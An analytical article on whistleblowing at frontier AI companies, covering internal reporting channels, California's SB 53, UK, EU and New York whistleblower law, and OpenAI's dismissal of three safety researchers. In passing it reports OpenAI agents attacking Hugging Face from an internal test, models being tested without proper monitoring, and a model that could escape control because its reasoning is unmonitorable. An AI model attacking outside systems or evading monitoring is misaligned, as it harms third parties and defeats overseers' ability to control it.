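OpenAI has separate procedures for misconduct and for what it calls AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally breaking the company's policies on safe development and testing. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest, then assigns a misconduct report to an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether a violation occurred.

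When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts on the subject and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

The separation makes sense for questions of judgement, because experts can disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and a manager who makes a reasonable decision has not committed misconduct. But an investigator can determine whether a test took place, since that is a question of fact.

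The missing test could fall under either procedure. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but intentional non-compliance would also be misconduct. A breach of the Frontier Governance Framework would be misconduct too if it violated SB 53. The employee should say which document requires the test and, if it is the legally binding Frontier Governance Framework, call the missing test a possible violation of law. If the employee describes it only as a worry about the model, OpenAI may never open an investigation.

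Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Under the July 2026 version, the officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or release models and decides how to interpret the policy. A report that a model was released without a required test could therefore go to the person who approved the release.

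Anthropic partly addresses this conflict by promising that at least one board member will receive any report about the officer's own conduct. In December 2025 such reports went to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The newer rule does not require the board member to be from outside management. An employee who doesn't know who approved a release would do better to choose the other executive.

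AIWI calls Anthropic's published reporting policy partial because it covers only the scaling policy, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. An employee who suspected a breach of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework would apparently have to rely on one of the unpublished policies.

### What the reporter hears, and when the board learns

| | First reply | Later updates | When the board learns |
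|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's channel | No deadline | Monthly | At least quarterly |
| OpenAI, misconduct | Aims for 2 business days | Within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances | The Audit Committee may hear of serious cases |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No deadline | When the review ends | Only if the company escalates the concern to the board's committee |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No deadline | None stated | Quarterly, or promptly if Anthropic confirms a material safety risk |

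A large developer has to meet SB 53's requirements even if its own policy leaves them out. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's policy did not mention four of these requirements: monthly updates on the status of the investigation and what the company has done in response, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights, and a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. It added that OpenAI may do these things in practice.

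AIWI still judged the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It counted the deadlines of two business days and 30 days among the improvements. But OpenAI sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct, so they may not help someone who reports a dangerous model.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a severe alert from its monitoring software can lead staff to pause an activity, but an employee who reports the same behaviour as a safety concern has no assurance that anyone will pause the activity.

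Quarterly reports may also reach the board too late. If an employee files a concern just after one report, the directors might not learn of it for three months. OpenAI made three major releases between May and September 2026, so a model could come out before the directors heard about a problem with it.

SB 53 lets a company withhold a report from any officer or director the report accuses, but it doesn't specify who should investigate, so the accused person's subordinates could do it. LawAI points out that the law requires a "reasonable" process without defining the word. A company could put its own lawyers in charge, whose duty is to the company rather than to the employee.

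At OpenAI, a safety report can also stall when Compliance decides that the right people are already handling the matter. AIWI found no way to appeal or to go directly to the board's committee.

Even a warning that reaches the board may not lead to quick action. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays an NDTV report, based on five unnamed sources, that OpenAI staff warned managers and the board about weak internal security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. One source said an executive reassigned a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work this August. It is unclear what the board did with the warnings in the meantime. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

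### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI, which had noted a month earlier that some companies had released fragments. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its policy is private because it applies only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, because the public has an interest in knowing whether a warning about a dangerous model would reach someone able to stop its release.

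The same institute scores companies on whether they state publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0, according to AIWI. A company that scored 0 has published no such protection, but it does not necessarily silence anyone.

In another survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), four companies said their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause. Outsiders cannot check these answers without seeing the policies. Employees can usually read their own company's policy, and it is worth doing so before they have anything to report. AIWI says it has evidence that many people at AI companies do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy.

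### Evidence that internal reporting works

The hotline records that Stubben and Welch studied are also the broadest evidence on whether internal reporting works. The records came from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic uses for anonymous reports. In a 2020 paper, Stubben and Welch found that, after allowing for differences such as size, companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the sums involved were smaller.

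One explanation is that employees report more when they trust the system, and managers then fix problems before they reach a court. Another is that well-run companies have both more trusting employees and fewer lawsuits. The study cannot fully separate these explanations, but it does give people a reason not to be reassured when a developer receives no reports.

The result is harder to apply to catastrophic risk from AI. Fines and lawsuits mostly follow harm that has already happened, and many hotline reports concern ordinary workplace complaints. A company could handle such complaints well and still ignore a warning that its managers had a commercial reason to reject.

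Aviation shows how reports of small problems can prevent large ones. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The American aviation regulator then set up a national reporting system and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Pilots, mechanics and controllers can report anything that seems unsafe, without proving that anyone broke a rule. NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. The threshold can be this low because anonymity and the waiver of penalties for honest mistakes mean that people risk little by reporting.

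AI companies lack several of these conditions. Pilots report to NASA, which doesn't employ them, but an AI employee using an internal channel reports to their own employer. Pilots mostly report their own errors, while the employee with the missing test may be reporting a superior's decision, and fears being fired more than a regulator's fine. Removing names also gives less protection to one of four people who worked on a test than to one pilot among thousands. And an internal report at one developer doesn't warn the others, just as United's didn't warn TWA.

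Anonymity is still worth having. Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in 15 industries for *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* and recommend that whistleblowing programmes offer anonymity, protection and financial rewards.

Reporting internally also carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in its documented retaliation cases. Some of the difference arises because a company can't easily punish an employee whose report it doesn't know about. The two figures also describe different groups, so they don't show how likely retaliation is, but they do support AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before filing a serious report.

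In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees dismissed by OpenAI, wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI said it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### When to stop relying on the internal route

Employees may go to an authority at any point, and OpenAI does not require them to notify the company first. When to go outside the company therefore depends mostly on whether it can still be expected to act in time.

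The clearest reason to escalate is getting no response by the date the employee gave in the report. That date should depend on when the harm could occur. If no harm is imminent, it's reasonable to wait for the first monthly update and send one reminder if it doesn't come.

An evasive reply from Compliance, such as "the right people are aware", is little better than silence, because the employee still doesn't know whether the test ran. If the company produces the log, the concern is settled. If it admits it skipped the test and explains why, the employee can ask someone above the decision-maker to reconsider. After that, a possible breach of a binding framework is a matter for an authority, but a disagreement about a judgement the framework leaves to the company usually isn't.

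An employee should also take the concern to someone else when the investigator took part in the decision in question. Another person inside the company may be enough, such as a board member who doesn't work for management. But if everyone who could investigate works under the person accused, raising the concern internally again is unlikely to help.

Retaliation, or any sign that someone is altering records, is a reason to stop reporting concerns internally at once. Further internal reports would then expose the employee to more harm and give the company more time to hide evidence.

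The last reason is that the company is about to do something it cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights. A training run can also be urgent if the danger arises during development.

Under European law, similar tests determine when someone who goes public is protected. OpenAI summarises them in an appendix for staff in the EU. They include a failure to act within the legal time limit, an imminent or manifest danger to the public, and a reasonable belief that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A confidential report to an authority should need less justification than these tests require.

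### A release in ten days

Suppose the employee files the report on a Monday and the company plans to release the model ten days later. Under a procedure like OpenAI's for misconduct, the employee should receive an acknowledgement by Wednesday. The next update is due 30 days after the report, when the public will have been using the model for 20 days.

The employee can work backwards from the release date. If the test takes three days, expert review takes one and managers need two more to act on the result, the test has to start by day 4, which is Friday. The report should therefore ask for the test log by Friday or, failing that, a delay. It should give the release date in the first line and ask Compliance to take the matter to the people who can postpone the release.

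If the log arrives by Friday, the employee can stop pursuing the concern. If the company starts the test and agrees not to release the model until it has reviewed the result, keeping the concern inside the company is also reasonable. A promise to investigate after the release is not enough.

If the company doesn't answer by Friday, the employee has to judge what the silence means. Before filing, they put the probability that the company skipped the test at 24%. Suppose that a company with a result would produce it by Friday six times in ten, and that a company without one never could. Silence is then two and a half times as likely if the company skipped the test, which raises the probability to 44%. On the invented scale used earlier, reporting to an authority is the best step when the probability is between 31% and 60%, so the employee should report to an authority on Friday, leave the internal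 report open, and not go to the press yet.

The type of release also matters. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can restrict or withdraw it later. The company could also launch the model on time without the tools that make hacking easier. These options might justify waiting a few more days before reporting to an authority. If the company plans to publish the weights, nobody can recall them after day 10. The employee might then reasonably report to an authority when filing internally on the first Monday, because 24% is already enough to make reporting better than doing nothing.

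If the release were 60 days away, silence on Friday would be much weaker evidence that the company has no result. Compliance would have little reason to hurry, and perhaps only one in ten companies that had a result would produce it that soon. The probability would rise only from 24% to 26%, and the update on day 30 would still leave a month to run the test.

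## Reporting to an authority and protection from retaliation

In California, an employee who has reasonable cause to suspect a breach of law and reports it to a government agency has a legal claim against the company if it punishes them for doing so. Employees have weaker protection when the danger they report doesn't involve a breach of law, and usually none when they take the concern to an outside expert instead of an authority. An employee should therefore consider the relevant law when deciding whom to report to and how to word the report.

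The law that applies depends mainly on where the employee works, not where the developer is headquartered. LawAI notes that California's rules cover only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. A researcher in London would normally rely on British law, and one in Dublin on Ireland's version of the EU rules. The table compares the main laws with a bill now before the US Congress.

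| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Belief standard | Permitted recipients | Earlier steps required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | A breach of law, including SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Any government agency; a superior; a colleague able to investigate | None | Damages, court orders, fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53's own rule | Covered employees | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause | Attorney general; a federal authority; a superior; a covered colleague able to investigate | None | As above |
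| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | A supervisor; any public body, including members of Congress | Try to tell a supervisor before a public body, with exceptions | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages in the worst cases |
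| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants; also helpers and relatives | A breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Reasonable grounds to believe it true | Internal channel; an authority; the public on conditions | None before an authority | Set by each country, with full compensation |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including agency staff | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and some other failures | Reasonable belief, stricter outside the company | Employer; lawyer; a listed authority; others on conditions | None before an authority | Compensation with no upper limit |
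| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Current and former employees, contractors | A breach of federal law on AI, a substantial and specific danger, or a serious security flaw | Reasonable belief | The government; people inside the company | None | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

A company can still dismiss someone in breach of these laws. The employee then has to bring a claim and may go without a salary until it ends. Under British law, a dismissed whistleblower can ask a tribunal, within seven days of dismissal, to continue their pay until the hearing.

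### California's two tiers

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code has long protected employees who report a breach of law. SB 53 extended this protection by making several of a developer's safety promises legal duties. An employee is now protected when reporting that a large developer did not follow its framework, misled the public about catastrophic risk, left required information out of its report on a new model, or failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident. The protection applies regardless of the employee's job or the number of people at risk. LawAI points out that employees have legal protection for the first time when they correct their company's public statements about frontier safety, but only if they report to the government or a suitable person inside the company.

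The second tier concerns dangers that don't involve a violation of the law. It protects only covered employees, whose work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when the danger results from a catastrophic risk.

Suppose an engineer who works on billing finds that the company skipped a hacking test its framework requires. The law protects the engineer from retaliation for reporting this to the attorney general. Now suppose the company ran every test it had promised, but the engineer sees that the model can help someone make a biological weapon in a way none of the tests measured. No one has broken the framework, so the law probably doesn't protect the billing engineer for reporting the danger, though it probably does protect a colleague on the safety team who reports it.

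A report of a breach may go to any government agency, but a report of a danger that breaks no law has to go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The Office of Emergency Services, which collects developers' incident reports, is a state agency, so it can receive the first kind of report but not the second. A covered employee who can't point to a breach is therefore safer writing to the attorney general, whose office also runs a whistleblower hotline.

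An employee who wants protection should therefore look for a breach first and name the document that creates the duty. At Anthropic, that document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, not the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Smaller frontier developers have no duty to follow a framework, so their employees have fewer breaches to report.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that shows how much still depends on the framework. A company finds that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. It adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Writing before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee who told the government would have any recourse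 if fired.

SB 53 helps this employee only in some cases. Tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, so the danger doesn't count as catastrophic unless the attacks would also injure or kill more than 50 people. For the same reason, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may not apply. The employee's best argument would be that the company's framework required adequate safeguards for a model this capable, as OpenAI's does. If the framework is vague, the employee would have to persuade a court that this reading was reasonable.

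### The objections, and the reasons for a narrow law

LawAI mainly objects that the bar is too high for dangers that break no law. Read literally, SB 53 does not protect an employee who warns the state about such a danger if it risks 49 deaths. LawAI knows of no precedent for this threshold and contrasts it with New York law, which covers a risk of significant harm to a single person. The deaths must also result from a single incident, which makes the bar harder to meet because an employee can rarely say in advance whether they would come in one event or many.

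The law also leaves out people who are likely to notice a problem, including the contractors who test models. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period could argue that they count as an employee. Outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection for reporting a danger or helping a government investigation. A whistleblower's relatives are also unprotected, though the EU Directive covers them. This matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

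SB 53 caps the fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Lawsuits are another deterrent, because an employee can sue for damages and the employee's lawyers can then demand the company's internal messages. New York also caps its penalty at $10,000, but its courts can add punitive damages when retaliation is wilful or malicious.

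There are good reasons not to protect every disclosure. Bullock and Arnold warn that a law without limits could let disgruntled employees give a company's technical secrets to its competitors and call it whistleblowing. LawAI accepts that the employees who manage these risks are best placed to judge them, so limiting reports of dangers that break no law to this group should make the reports better informed. In the laboratory game described earlier, protecting every report led to more unfounded claims, which also supports some limit on protection.

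These reasons justify some of SB 53's limits better than others. Concern about trade secrets is a reason to restrict who may receive a report, but not to exclude contractors, since a contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general reveals no more to competitors than an employee would. The need for informed reports is also a poor reason to exclude contractors who test models for a living. The 50-death threshold filters out weak claims, but it does so by the size of the harm rather than the quality of the evidence, so a well-documented risk of 40 deaths doesn't qualify even though a thinly supported risk of 60 may reach a court.

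New York's law protects individual contractors and covers any substantial and specific danger to the public. But before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public, a reasonable fear that the company would destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and won't act. An employee in New York who filed an internal report on Monday has made that effort. Whether four days is a reasonable chance to respond would depend on how soon the company planned to release the model.

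### How British and European law raise the bar as the audience widens

The California and New York statutes protect employees who report concerns within the company or to public bodies, but not those who take them to a newspaper. British and European law protects some disclosures to the public, but under stricter conditions than reports made to the employer or an authority.

| Audience | UK | EU |
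|---|---|---|
| The employer | The worker reasonably believes the information tends to show a listed failure, and that reporting it is in the public interest | The worker has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true |
| An authority | The worker also reasonably believes that the allegation is substantially true and within the authority's remit | The same as for the employer |
| The press or the public | The worker also does not act for personal gain, acts reasonably in all the circumstances, and has already reported the matter or has good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up | An authority failed to act in time, or the worker has reasonable grounds to expect retaliation or little prospect of effective action from it |
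| The public, in the gravest cases | The failure is exceptionally serious; no earlier report is necessary | The breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as irreversible damage |

In Britain, an employee should write the report differently when it goes to an authority instead of the employer. The employee with the missing test put the probability that the company skipped it at 44%. Someone who thinks an allegation is more likely false than true can't easily claim to believe it substantially true. But the employee knows directly that the framework requires the test, that no result appears in the usual folder, and that the company did not produce the log when asked. A report that states these facts and asks the authority to find out whether the test took place is more accurate and easier to defend than one that accuses the company of skipping it.

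The report must also go to the right authority. The UK government publishes a list of bodies that may receive protected reports, each for its own subject, such as the Information Commissioner for data protection. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these subjects. Members of the House of Commons are on the list too, so an employee who can't find a suitable regulator can write to an MP.

Motive matters less in Britain than it did in the Boeing case. The law can still protect a report made in bad faith, but a tribunal may reduce the compensation by up to a quarter. Disclosures to the press are usually not protected if the employee makes them for personal gain, for example by selling the story.

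The EU Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It lets an employee report directly to a national authority or the European AI Office, and it covers breaches that have occurred or are very likely to. An employee could therefore report that a company is about to release a model without an assessment the Act requires. A departure from the Code of Practice is a less certain basis for a report, because the Code is only one way of complying with the Act. But the Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, which may help when a company has kept to their wording.

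European deadlines are too long to help when a release is ten days away. An authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases, and only then can an employee go public because nobody acted. To go public sooner, the employee would have to show reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger, retaliation or a cover-up. A missing test is weak evidence of an imminent danger, since it shows only that nobody measured the model's ability. The employee's position would be much stronger if a test result exceeded the capability threshold and a manager decided to release the model anyway.

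### The bill in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI employees, but some general laws help in special cases. For instance, employees who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled its investors are protected and may receive a reward. Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in awards to over 444 people since 2012. These protections don't apply when a company endangers the public without misleading its investors.

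Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a danger, even if the danger breaks no law and regardless of how many deaths it could cause. It would also cover reports of security flaws that could let a foreign government steal a model. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), an employee would have six years to bring a claim but would get no reward for reporting.

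The bill had not passed by early November 2026. In late September Grassley had tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will no longer lead the Judiciary Committee. The bill could plausibly be reintroduced, because it has support in both parties.

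Some advocates want Congress to use the delay to improve the bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues for widening the current proposals and fitting them to the AI industry. Bullock and Arnold think the bill already strikes roughly the right balance, although they concede it probably wouldn't protect someone who reports a highly speculative danger.

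A different federal proposal could weaken the protection Californians already have. Wiblin's article *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* reports that Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill that would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. The article strongly criticizes the draft. If Congress passed the bill in that form, breaching a published framework might no longer violate any state law, and an employee who reported the breach would then lose the first tier of protection. The second tier might survive, since it doesn't depend on a breach.

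### The exit agreements of 2024

Contracts can silence employees even when the law would protect them. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold explain that a former employee who signed would have had to refrain indefinitely from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of facts already public.

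Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign the agreement and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements. The episode led to the open letter of June 2024. Its signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

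The law has since closed part of the gap. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from telling the recipients it lists about a breach of the law or a catastrophic danger. British and EU law already made such terms unenforceable against protected disclosures, and the bill in Congress would do the same across the United States. A 2016 federal law gives immunity from trade-secret liability to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law.

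These rules cover reports to the authorities. They don't give a former employee a general right to criticise the company in public or to share its secrets with an outside expert. OpenAI's promise not to enforce its old agreements binds only OpenAI, and Bullock and Arnold note that another developer could still propose similar terms. Even an unenforceable agreement may keep someone quiet if they can't afford to test it in court.

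### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and had criticised the pace or direction of AI development. Balesni and Korbak had argued for preserving researchers' ability to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Wang had helped start a campaign for slower development. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

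The fullest account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. METR had hired him to help analyse the attack. Some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

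The researchers said OpenAI gave them different reasons for their firings. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said the company cited how he had communicated with METR, though he described that communication as his job, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was the concerns he had raised about monitoring. Wang said the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, had opened a sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it at once.

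All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. In their open letter, the three also say they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

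OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. KJZZ reports that the company told NPR the three had violated its policies more than once and the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and generally keeps employment matters private.

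The timing gives each side some support. The three had criticised OpenAI for months without losing their jobs, and the investigation followed a real leak, which fits the company's account. But OpenAI has not publicly identified a document or secret that any of them mishandled. The use of disappearing messages proves little either way. Korbak calls it a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and if he is right, many people with nothing to hide do it. It also means the messages that could have settled what the researchers told Greenblatt are gone.

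Critics of OpenAI see a pattern of dismissals after employees raise concerns. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts former researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied that his concerns were the reason. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Both cases are hard to judge because the company holds most of the evidence about why it acted.

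A court in California could obtain that evidence. If the three sued, they would first have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Useful documents would include the policy in force at the time, any permission to speak to Greenblatt, and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal with outsiders. If OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from staff who raised no concerns, its explanation would be much weaker.

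The first step might be the harder one for the researchers. As safety staff, they were probably covered employees, and telling an executive or a board member about a danger can count as a protected report. But they would need to show that they had reported a breach of law or a specific and substantial danger. A court might see a proposal that the industry avoid certain model designs as one side of a research debate. A memo saying that a particular model could escape OpenAI's control because nobody could monitor its reasoning would better support a claim.

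On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the letter also cites a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. News coverage up to the start of December mentions neither a reply from OpenAI to the letter nor a lawsuit by the three researchers.

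### Whether the law protects talking to outside evaluators

California law would clearly have protected Korbak or Balesni if they had reported a suspected breach of law to the state's attorney general. It is much less likely to protect a conversation with METR or Redwood, because both are private nonprofits rather than government agencies, and their staff are not OpenAI employees with the authority to investigate. New York's law has the same gap. The bill in Congress would probably have it too, since Bullock and Arnold read the bill as excluding disclosures to watchdog groups.

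British law is more flexible about reports to outsiders. If an employer authorises a procedure for reporting concerns to an outsider, a worker who follows it has the same protection as one who tells the employer. Without that authorisation, the worker could still be protected for telling an outside evaluator, but only if the report met the conditions for a disclosure to the public. A tribunal would consider who received the information, so telling an expert in confidence should be easier to justify than telling a newspaper.

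The EU Directive lets a company appoint a third party, which could be an evaluator, to run its internal reporting channel. If the evaluator doesn't have that role, a private message to it doesn't fit well into the Directive's reporting categories, because the message goes neither to an authority nor to the public.

An employee who is unsure whether a concern is sound might learn from an outside expert within an hour that a missing test doesn't matter, which would prevent a false alarm. But in California, the employee takes less legal risk by sending the same facts to the attorney general than by showing them to the expert. One reason is that a government lawyer has a duty to keep some secrets, while an outside researcher may work with a competitor next year. The employee can reduce the risk of consulting an expert by getting written permission first or by asking a general question that contains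 no company information. It is safer to show the details to an independent employment lawyer.

Companies can remove much of the doubt. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic did something close to this in October when it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Anthropic employees know roughly what the exceptions are, even if they disagree with them.

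OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms Apollo announced, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

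These rules make authorised conversations safer for OpenAI's staff, but they don't give staff a way to report a departure from its safety commitments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the agreements limit whom the assessors can talk to, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If an employee mentions the missing hacking test to an assessor, the assessor might have no mandate to pursue it. The attorney general can at least treat the missing test as a possible breach of state law.

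## When regulators should inquire, compel or sue

A regulator can demand the log of a missing safety test, which an employee or a journalist can only ask for. The more harm a step would do if the suspicion were wrong, the more evidence a regulator should have before taking it. Asking a question does very little harm, so one specific sign of a departure is enough to justify it. An order to stop work on a model, or a public lawsuit, can do lasting damage to a company that did nothing wrong, so those steps require much better evidence or a danger too urgent to wait for it.

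American law has long let officials investigate before they have proof of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, may investigate a company only on suspicion that it is breaking the law, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not". The agency's demand for information must still be reasonably specific and relevant to its work.

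### What should trigger each step

| Step | Reasonable trigger | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informal question | A specific commitment and a sign that the company may not have kept it | A few hours' work on each side |
| Demand for documents | An evasive answer, a risk that someone will destroy records, or an incident grave enough by itself | Weeks of staff time, and bad publicity if the demand is public |
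| Evaluation of the model | Documents that leave open how dangerous the model is, or that conflict with events | Delay, and some risk to the company's secrets |
| Order to add safeguards or halt | Good evidence of a continuing danger that the company won't or can't fix in time | A useful model withheld, and ground lost to competitors |
| Fine | Proof that the company broke a binding rule | Punishment of an innocent company |
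| Lawsuit | Enough evidence to expect to prove a breach, or a refusal that blocks further inquiry | Years of expense and a public accusation |

If the employee reports the missing hacking test, an official can write to the company and ask for the log. The company can settle the matter the same day by sending it. If the company sends only a general assurance, the natural next step is a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony.

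A log may also show that the test took place but used a weak method. In that case, more documents won't reveal what the model can do, so the regulator needs someone to test it.

An order addresses a future danger, while a fine punishes a past breach. A company that skipped a test, admitted it and ran the test a week later may deserve a fine, but the regulator has nothing left to order. An order may still be needed when a company has kept every promise in a weak framework, if its model is dangerous enough.

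In California, the attorney general has to sue a developer and persuade a court to impose a fine, because he cannot impose one himself.

### From an allegation to a subpoena in California

The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was strong enough to justify an informal question, because the group cited a specific clause and OpenAI had itself disclosed that the disputed safeguards were missing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders don't know whether his office asked OpenAI anything.

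A useful letter would have asked when OpenAI adopted its reading of the clause, how long its monitoring of internal use was delayed, and what it would do when a model could work alone for days. The last two questions addressed the kind of weakness that mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test. But the attack involved later models, and OpenAI could have answered all three questions honestly and still missed the warnings in May and June.

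OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack. That was reason enough to demand documents, because the incident was serious and the company held the relevant records. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena came about ten weeks after OpenAI's confirmation, though the state may have asked questions privately before then.

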